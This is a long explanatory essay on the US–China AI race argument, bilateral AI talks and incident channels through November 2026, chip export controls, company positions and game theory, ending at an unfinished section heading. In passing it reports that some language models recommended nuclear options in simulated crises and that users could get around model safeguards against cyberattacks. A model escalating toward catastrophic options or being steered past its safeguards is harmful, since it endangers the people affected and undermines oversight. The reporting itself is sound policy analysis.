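# The US–China AI race, early nuclear arms control, and whether an AI accord could be enforced

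## What is the race argument, and what have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China build the most capable systems, but both governments treat the technology as a source of military and economic strength. Many American officials and executives make the race argument, which holds that the United States must build advanced AI because China will build it anyway. This argument can be used against nearly any proposal to slow down, because it implies that a country that holds back will fall behind its rival, whatever the dangers. Yet the two governments have discussed those dangers since 2024, and by November 2026 they had reached a few understandings, none of which limits what either country may build.

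People who use the race argument seldom set it out in full. Written as steps, it runs like this:

1. The rival is building the same thing.
2. Whoever is first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. No agreement can make restraint mutual.
4. So we must build.

President Donald Trump stated nearly all of the race argument at a press conference on 20 November 2026. He told reporters that the United States was leading, China was second and nobody else was close. "But whoever wins SI wins," he added, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general since September 2026. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

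Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prepared the American side's AI talks with China, reached the same conclusion that day ("We must stay ahead") but for a different reason. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because better models are the best defence against the Chinese models that attackers already use. This argument rests only on the belief that defenders must have better tools than attackers, so someone could accept it while doubting that the first country to reach some level of AI wins for good.

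The claim about mutual restraint also covers two different reasons for refusing a limit. A government may expect the other side to cheat, or it may be ahead and not want to lose its lead. Trump gave the second reason after the September 2026 summit in Washington. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he put the lead at a year or a year and a half. Good inspection could in principle reassure a government that fears cheating, but it would not persuade one that wants to keep its lead. An accord would have to offer that government something worth more than the lead.

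### The terms, and four kinds of accord

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data on specialised chips. This processing is called compute, and engineers count it in individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Compute interests diplomats because it depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can measure more easily than ideas.

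An AI accord is any agreement between states that limits AI development or use, or that obliges the parties to disclose something about it. For example, two governments might promise that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10^27 operations. Compliance is conduct that matches the promise, whatever the motive, so a country that stays under the ceiling only because it lacks the chips still complies. Verification is collecting and judging evidence on whether each party is complying, from chip purchases and power use to inspectors' reports. Enforcement is the set of consequences that leave a party worse off for breaking the promise than for keeping it. The three do not always occur together. A government may detect a violation and do nothing about it, and a country may comply for years while nobody outside can confirm it.

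Accords could ask for very different things. In rising order of ambition, there are four main kinds:

1. **Incident notification.** Each government warns the other when an AI system has caused serious harm, or may be about to, in a way that could cross borders or look like an attack.
2. **Disclosure of large training runs.** Each government tells the other when a developer on its territory trains a model with more than an agreed amount of compute.
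3. **Caps.** The parties set a ceiling on the compute that goes into a model, or on what a model may be able to do.
4. **A halt.** Developers stop training models more capable than those that already exist, for a fixed period or until the parties agree to resume.

These steps are ordered by how much a government could gain by cheating. A government that fails to report an accident avoids some embarrassment and perhaps protects a secret. One that hides a training run conceals how far along it is, which is a bigger advantage. (President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required this kind of disclosure within the United States, making companies report runs above 10^26 operations to the government, until Trump revoked it in January 2025.) Under a cap, a cheat gets a better model than anyone who obeys. Under a halt, it gains the most because everyone else has stopped. Notification therefore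 needs almost no verification or enforcement, and each later step needs more.

Only caps and halts require a government to hold back, so an incident hotline cannot settle the race argument. A hotline between Washington and Beijing could work well for decades or go unanswered, and neither outcome would show whether the two governments would accept a limit.

The case for starting with notification is mostly practical. Godek and Elmgren's proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argued that Washington and Beijing can keep such a forum going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The first attempt at a forum on AI fell short on at least the first condition, regular meetings.

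### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and in May 2024 their officials met in Geneva for the first official dialogue. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as modest. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, Washington sent the senior director for technology and national security from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Beijing's delegation came under the foreign ministry department that handles North America and Oceania. That choice suggests that China saw the meeting at least partly as a matter of its relations with Washington, though it is weak evidence.

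After the Geneva talks, the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Their emphasis differed slightly, with Washington describing open channels on AI risk as part of managing competition responsibly and Beijing stressing the need to carry out what the two leaders had already agreed. Neither government announced a commitment, so the talks fell short even of incident notification.

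Beijing's press release on August 2024 talks between Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested there would be a second round of the AI dialogue (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on*, 2024), but it did not take place. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found it remarkable that the two countries had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024, more than two years earlier. The Geneva channel and the State Department's envoy post both disappeared in the change of administration, according to the Asia Society paper.

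In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In mid-2026 the Asia Society still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It fits none of the four kinds of accord, because it covers the use of AI in one decision, not AI development. It also included no means of verification, and satellite photographs can't show whether a general is reading advice from a colleague or a program.

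The sentence leaves a good deal open even if both sides fully honour it. Lonergan, in an essay for War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on defence and strategy, points out that AI can shape a nuclear decision long before a human gives the order. Software that interprets early-warning data may report a threat that doesn't exist. Software that proposes courses of action may favour escalatory ones, and in simulated crises some large language models, including DeepSeek's, have been more inclined to recommend nuclear options.

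### The dialogue and the incident channel of September 2026

Official talks revived when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A concrete proposal came in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's return visit to Washington. The American side proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

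Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington policy institute, told ThePrint that results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents would be an important start. In the same report, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese side worries about whether the United States regulates its own most advanced models enough, a concern Americans do not often hear about.

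The summit of 24 to 26 September produced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, but only Beijing stated a common purpose, at least in general terms. The White House described a forum for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Beijing's readout of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes in War on the Rocks, used the same language about exchanging views, but added that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control.

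According to the White House, both sides agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Chinese state media still used "artificial intelligence" in their account of the next summit, two months later. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to rely on either government's account of what the other has accepted.

The more serious gap is that nobody has defined an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House fact sheet left the term undefined, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it equally unclear what kind of notification each side would owe the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-November public statements had not settled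 these questions and still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The September agreement is so far only an outline of incident notification, the least demanding of the four kinds of agreement. Without a definition, each government decides for itself whether an event warrants a call, so failing to call can never count as a breach and there is nothing to verify.

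American officials also wanted to limit how far the talks would go. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Bessent outlined a somewhat fuller programme in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Exchanging test methods would be a step towards disclosure, but a country could do it without revealing anything about the models themselves, including which ones it is training and how much compute they take.

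### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Beijing published its account first. Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua. Washington had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

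Bessent gave the American version the next day, telling the business channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". If so, this would go well beyond Lima, extending from the use of nuclear weapons to all military activity.

One reason for caution about the claim is that the Chinese account does not mention military decisions. The reappearance of "human control" in November is weak evidence of a new commitment, even if the phrase could be read to cover armies, because Beijing had used almost the same phrase in September, before anyone spoke of a military understanding. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, also contrasted Bessent's statement with the Chinese foreign ministry's more cautious position.

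Bessent's own wording also shifted during the interview. At one point he said the rule covered "any" military decision, at another "major military actions", and then the launch of a "major military operation". Under the widest wording, a person would have to take part whenever software picked out a target, while the narrowest would let a commander approve an operation in the morning and leave the individual strikes to machines. Centrum.cz raised this question about individual strikes, and the administration had not answered it. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the summit.

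The presidents may well have told each other something like what Bessent describes. But the understanding was only spoken, the US has described it in three ways, and China has not mentioned it, so neither country can hold the other to much. By Bessent's own account, it also does not limit the race, since he told CNBC that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

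Trump then made a broader-sounding announcement, saying at his press conference on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". This was a new position for a president who had long argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, said that there were no details of what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would begin or how the rules would apply. Frudd reported that Trump told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

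The more specific phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a financial news site's account of a Trump interview with NBC. In the same interview, Trump admitted that "we didn't get into the definition". The phrase appears in neither the Chinese account nor the Reuters and NPR reports, so it should carry little weight. "Joint guardrails" is better attested, though it states only one party's intent. Neither phrase has any content yet, so neither describes a cap.

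The two governments kept competing while they talked. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese firms had been able to rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue convened in November, as the White House had promised. EconoTimes still listed the talks as due on 17 November, and the press accounts of Shenzhen describe no separate session of officials. Trump and Xi are next due to meet on 14 and 15 December in Miami, at the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Reuters expected that meeting to cover tariffs and the trade truce.

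### Confidence-building and its limits

Lonergan's essay in War on the Rocks, which predates Shenzhen, describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what either can do. She argues that they are not arms control because they would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of power, and they carry no verification or enforcement. The description fits the Shenzhen announcements equally well, if anything comes of them.

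Lonergan does not mean this as a dismissal. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misreading each other. They reached an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972 for similar reasons. The hotline led to two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber crises. An AI channel could serve a similar purpose. According to Lonergan, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly set off a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. A government in that position would want to question the other side and get an answer within minutes.

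Such measures are weak because a party can abandon them with almost no penalty. Russia did so in 2023, when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Lonergan also warns that negotiating can become an end in itself. But she sees some value even in measures that fail, because a rival that suddenly departs from the behaviour it had led others to expect gives them early warning.

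Some specialists want the two governments to go further and agree to real arms control for AI, but Lonergan doubts that it is within reach. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in new ones. AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and governments reluctant to reveal what they have. No one knows how large the military advantage from AI will be, so neither side wants to give it up in advance.

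People who favour the talks tend to agree that the two sides don't trust each other. Brookings and Tsinghua have led unofficial exchanges on AI and national security for seven years, and a guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) described their setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommended narrower work, such as joint exercises, shared terminology and a way of communicating about incidents. She was thinking of a case where one side's AI system malfunctions and the other side mistakes this for a deliberate attack. A phone call can help even between governments that distrust each other, because the caller gives up no capability and the listener can still disbelieve what it hears.

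## How has the race argument shaped American policy?

American officials used the race argument for years before Trump's press conference in November 2026. They have used it to defend contradictory policies, including both tighter and looser limits on selling AI chips to China. The reason an official gives for a decision may not be the real one. The race argument plausibly changed a decision when the decision shifted after someone raised it, or when the decision made the government or its allies give up something they would rather have kept. Where the people making the argument already wanted the policy, for profit or because they dislike regulation, it may only have made the policy easier to defend.

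### Chip export controls, 2021 to 2024

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, made an early official version of the race argument. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," the commissioners wrote in their final report of March 2021. They asked Congress to double non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but Congress never came close to that amount. They wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, and they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia and China would comply. Senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google sat on the commission, and their companies stood to gain from the spending it recommended.

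The commission's ideas about chips had more effect. In September 2022 Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the tools for making them, without a licence. BIS later said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

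The race argument probably did change policy on export controls. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, was earning a fifth or more of its data-centre revenue in China, and no large American industry was asking for the controls. Officials accepted lost sales and likely Chinese retaliation to hold a rival back. But supporting the controls requires accepting only part of the race argument, because someone can want to slow China down without concluding that the United States must build as fast as it can.

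BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia designed chips for Chinese customers that fell just under the original limits. It tightened them again in December 2024 and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers. The rule would also have controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

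### Loosening and tightening under Trump

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Two months later, the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip it had weakened to satisfy earlier controls. In December 2025, Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 in return for the US government receiving 25% of the proceeds.

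Officials presented selling the chips, too, as a way to win the race. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" so that they would not build their own. This could be right, but the race argument supports both selling the chips and withholding them, so it can't explain why the government chose to sell. Nvidia's lobbying, the revenue and the trade talks with Beijing explain the choice better, and Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets.

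The rule of 16 November 2026 on remote access reversed the direction of policy. Earlier controls had mostly applied to the chips themselves. BIS justified the change by saying it would make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (rule quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, scores just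 under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre may need new authorisation if it starts renting capacity to Chinese companies after installing the chips. Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. American companies operating there are largely exempt.

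The race argument explains the content of this rule well, but perhaps not its timing. Jensen Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after reports of, among other things, a relationship with a Chinese business associate. Johnson wrote that she reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and her company, Megaspeed, and that some of those chips may have gone to China. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and a sign of how the Huang affair was influencing policy. Most likely, officials already wanted the rule and the scandal made it harder to delay.

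### The Manhattan Project comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the fullest versions of the race argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI systems could do the work of an AI researcher. Large numbers of these systems could then make a decade of progress in AI in a year or less and produce superintelligence in the researchers' sense. He argued that whoever built it first would have a decisive military advantage, even with a lead of only months. He expected the US government to take control of the work, as it had with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project.

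Aschenbrenner also argued that if two countries are level, neither can stop to fix a dangerous system without falling behind, but a country that is a year or two ahead can use some of that time to make its systems safe. This argument later appeared in more cautious writing. He has since founded an investment fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in the build-out he called for, though that doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

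An advisory body to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed in November 2024 that the government set up its own programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to get to advanced AI first. Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the same comparison three months later, when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". An essay in War on the Rocks cites both statements.

The closest thing Washington has created to the commission's programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order describes the United States as in a decisive technological race and compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. But its purpose is different. The Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and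 data so that scientists can use AI to make discoveries faster. The department had proposed a similar programme under Biden in 2024. So the order used the language of a race to present a science project that the department already wanted, while private companies went on building the frontier models.

### The case against regulation

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, compared AI to the space race and called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes the plan as calling for the removal of "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead".

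Competition with China probably did not cause this policy. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The party opposes regulation in most industries and would probably have opposed it in AI whatever China was doing.

The race argument also failed in Congress. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that dozens of different state laws would help China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from Trump's tax bill. Several prominent Republicans opposed a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, which also failed. In December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, writing that "to win", American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation.

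The June 2026 executive order on testing advanced models is better evidence that the race argument has influenced policy. An earlier draft would have let the government see new models 90 days before their release. Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he feared that the policy could dull America's technological edge, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Less than two weeks later, he signed a version that reduced the review to a month at most, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Companies don't have to take part or share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

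In this case, the president objected to a draft by citing the American lead, and a weaker text followed within days. This is unusually direct evidence that the race argument shaped policy, but it isn't conclusive, because a shorter review also suited the companies.

The race argument does not always win. That same month, the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their safeguards against cyberattacks. It had to rely on export control law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The administration's willingness to stop a leading American developer suggests that it did not consider every week of the race decisive.

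### The race argument in companies

Companies use the race argument most freely when it supports a policy that would save them money. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the government to protect its right to train models on copyrighted material. It wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American companies did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI for training on their work, and the company would have wanted the protection even if China had no AI industry. The Action Plan that followed in July did not address copyright.

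Anthropic's position is harder to judge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has supported export controls for years, and continued to do so after DeepSeek came close to American models in some respects at lower cost. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the controls served the vital purpose of "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

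Controls on Chinese competitors help Anthropic commercially, so its support for them proves little about its motives. But it did give up some customers in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies anywhere whose majority owners are in China or other restricted regions. Anthropic says it was the only frontier developer to do so.

In February 2026 the company applied the race argument to itself. It had pledged to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe, but it dropped that pledge in the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could be another American company, so this version of the race argument does not depend on China. A pause by one company might well achieve little while others carry on. But the pledge had some value because it applied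 even when stopping was expensive, and a company has commercial reasons to avoid stopping. An outsider can't tell whether those reasons or the limited effect of pausing alone mattered more in the decision.

### Calls for restraint in 2026

A few months later, in June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on governments to regulate AI much as they regulate aircraft. Developers using more than a set amount of compute would have to submit their models to outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

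Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He kept the premise of the race argument, that not building AI at all could leave it to authoritarian powers, but called building it too fast "reckless". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier laboratory, that companies in democratic countries agree on a pace, and that governments seek agreements with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and going as far as a full pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call.

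The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece, finds an unresolved tension in the essay: Amodei wants the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead through stricter chip controls. The two aims can be compatible for a while if export controls slow China more than an agreed pace slows American companies, since the lead would then grow even as both slowed. But China has little reason to join such an arrangement if it means accepting permanent second place. In thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz had already objected that an earlier Amodei essay essentially committed Anthropic to racing by assuming that others would go ahead regardless.

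Trump rejected the proposal the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, was more open to safety measures but did not want to "lose our edge" to China.

Over the following days Trump added other reasons. He called the warnings "a hoax", said robots would not take over the world, and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", Garekar reported. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected Amodei of seeking rules that would keep out newer competitors. Sacks wrote that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without "anyone else's permission".

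Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax does not need China as a reason to keep going, so it is hard to attribute Trump's refusal to the race argument, though it gave him a reason that a worried public could accept. He changed his explanation again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, declaring that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the longer extract printed by The Daily Jagran (2026), he mentions the technology's "tremendous potential" but not a Chinese threat, although he has often warned elsewhere that global rules would hold his country back against China.

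### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary understanding between a government and companies, so it is not an AI accord between states. The signatories endorsed four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

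1. Controls within each company to monitor what its models can do and to stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the board to oversee the rest.

Trump called the document "morally binding". Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

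In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States examined the accord's text. The law requires the committee's own agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. No government lawyer would accept those words in a binding agreement, because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The signatories say "will" only about meeting regularly to agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text appoints no common auditor and prescribes no method of testing.

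The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, the subject of Amodei's essay. The race argument may have helped keep such a limit out. But Trump already preferred light regulation, and the companies had little reason to demand penalties for themselves, so the accord would probably have been voluntary anyway.

### Could the lead be traded for an agreement?

The best defence of American policy since 2022 is that it has kept a lead which the United States could later use in a negotiation. A government that is behind has nothing to offer in return for restraint. If Washington had let China buy all the chips it wanted, Beijing would be better placed to race and would have less reason to accept a limit. Supporters of the controls add that the diplomatic damage is already done, so lifting them now would give away the advantage without winning back much trust. On this view, a country should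 give up its advantages only as part of a treaty. A lead also gives the United States time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner described.

This is a serious argument, and Trump's claim that Beijing wants to slow American progress gives it some support. If he is right, the United States has something China would make concessions to get. It is harder to show that the controls created the lead, because American companies also have more money and started earlier.

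The bigger difficulty is that a lead only helps in bargaining if the country that has it is willing to trade it. Trump ruled that out after the September summit, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. Washington has bargained with chips, but for rare-earth magnets and a share of Nvidia's sales, not limits on AI. Amodei's proposal would use the lead for bargaining, as its defenders describe, but the administration has not taken it up.

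## When does a rival's programme make it rational to build?

Even if the race argument is right that China will build advanced AI, its conclusion follows only if a country does better by building than by holding back when its rival is building. Building would usually be better if losing the race were the worst that could happen. But if the race could end in disaster for both countries, the better choice depends on how likely the disaster is and how bad losing would be. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, shows how the better choice changes with the odds and the stakes.

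### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up in a race even if neither wants to dominate the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic explanation, which is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own before the First World War, Britain saw it as a threat.

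AI, too, can be used for both defence and attack. Bessent argues for staying ahead because better models are the best defence against attackers. But a model that finds holes in American software so that engineers can patch them can also find holes in Chinese software, and Beijing can't tell which use Washington intends. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to measure than older weapons. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capability are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may enter a confrontation expecting to win.

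Jervis argues that the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose if it trusted a rival and was cheated. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. He gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

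### Three games with the same four outcomes

If the United States and China each choose between building and holding back, there are four possible outcomes. Three well-known games differ only in how the players rank these outcomes. The table shows the American ranking in each game. The Chinese ranking is the same with the two countries' roles swapped.

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
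| Prisoner's dilemma | Only the US builds | Neither builds | Both build | Only China builds |
| Stag hunt | Neither builds | Only the US builds | Both build | Only China builds |
| Chicken | Only the US builds | Neither builds | Only China builds | Both build |

RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the prisoner's dilemma to a 1950s thought experiment at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Police question two partners in crime separately, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the AI version, the United States does better by building whatever China does, because it wins if China holds back and avoids losing if China builds. China reasons the same way, so both build and get their third-best outcome, when they could have had their second-best by both holding back.

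This game best supports the race argument, because the United States would choose to build even if it were certain of China's restraint. That result holds if the two sides choose only once, but the threat of retaliation can change it if they choose repeatedly.

In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off after a rabbit and ruin the hunt for the rest. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave should leave too. In the AI version, each country most wants neither to build, and builds only if it expects the other to. Wagman (2026) describes this game in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* when she writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

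In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, both die. Kluth suggests in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that this may fit AI better than the prisoner's dilemma. He borrows an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. If AI is a game of chicken, a country that is certain its rival will build should hold back, because it would be worse off if both built than if only the rival did. Each side therefore has a reason to look as if it can't be stopped. Trump's remark that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" would be sound tactics in chicken, as long as China believed him and was not trying the same thing.

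People who reason about a rival sometimes forget one of the four possible outcomes, that neither side builds. Jervis found an example in a British army memo of 1903, when Britain and Russia were both thinking of building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and it favoured building without ever mentioning that neither might. People who argue for racing China on AI leave out the same outcome when they assume that China will build anyway. That assumption is legitimate if no agreement could hold, but they have to show that separately.

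### A worked example

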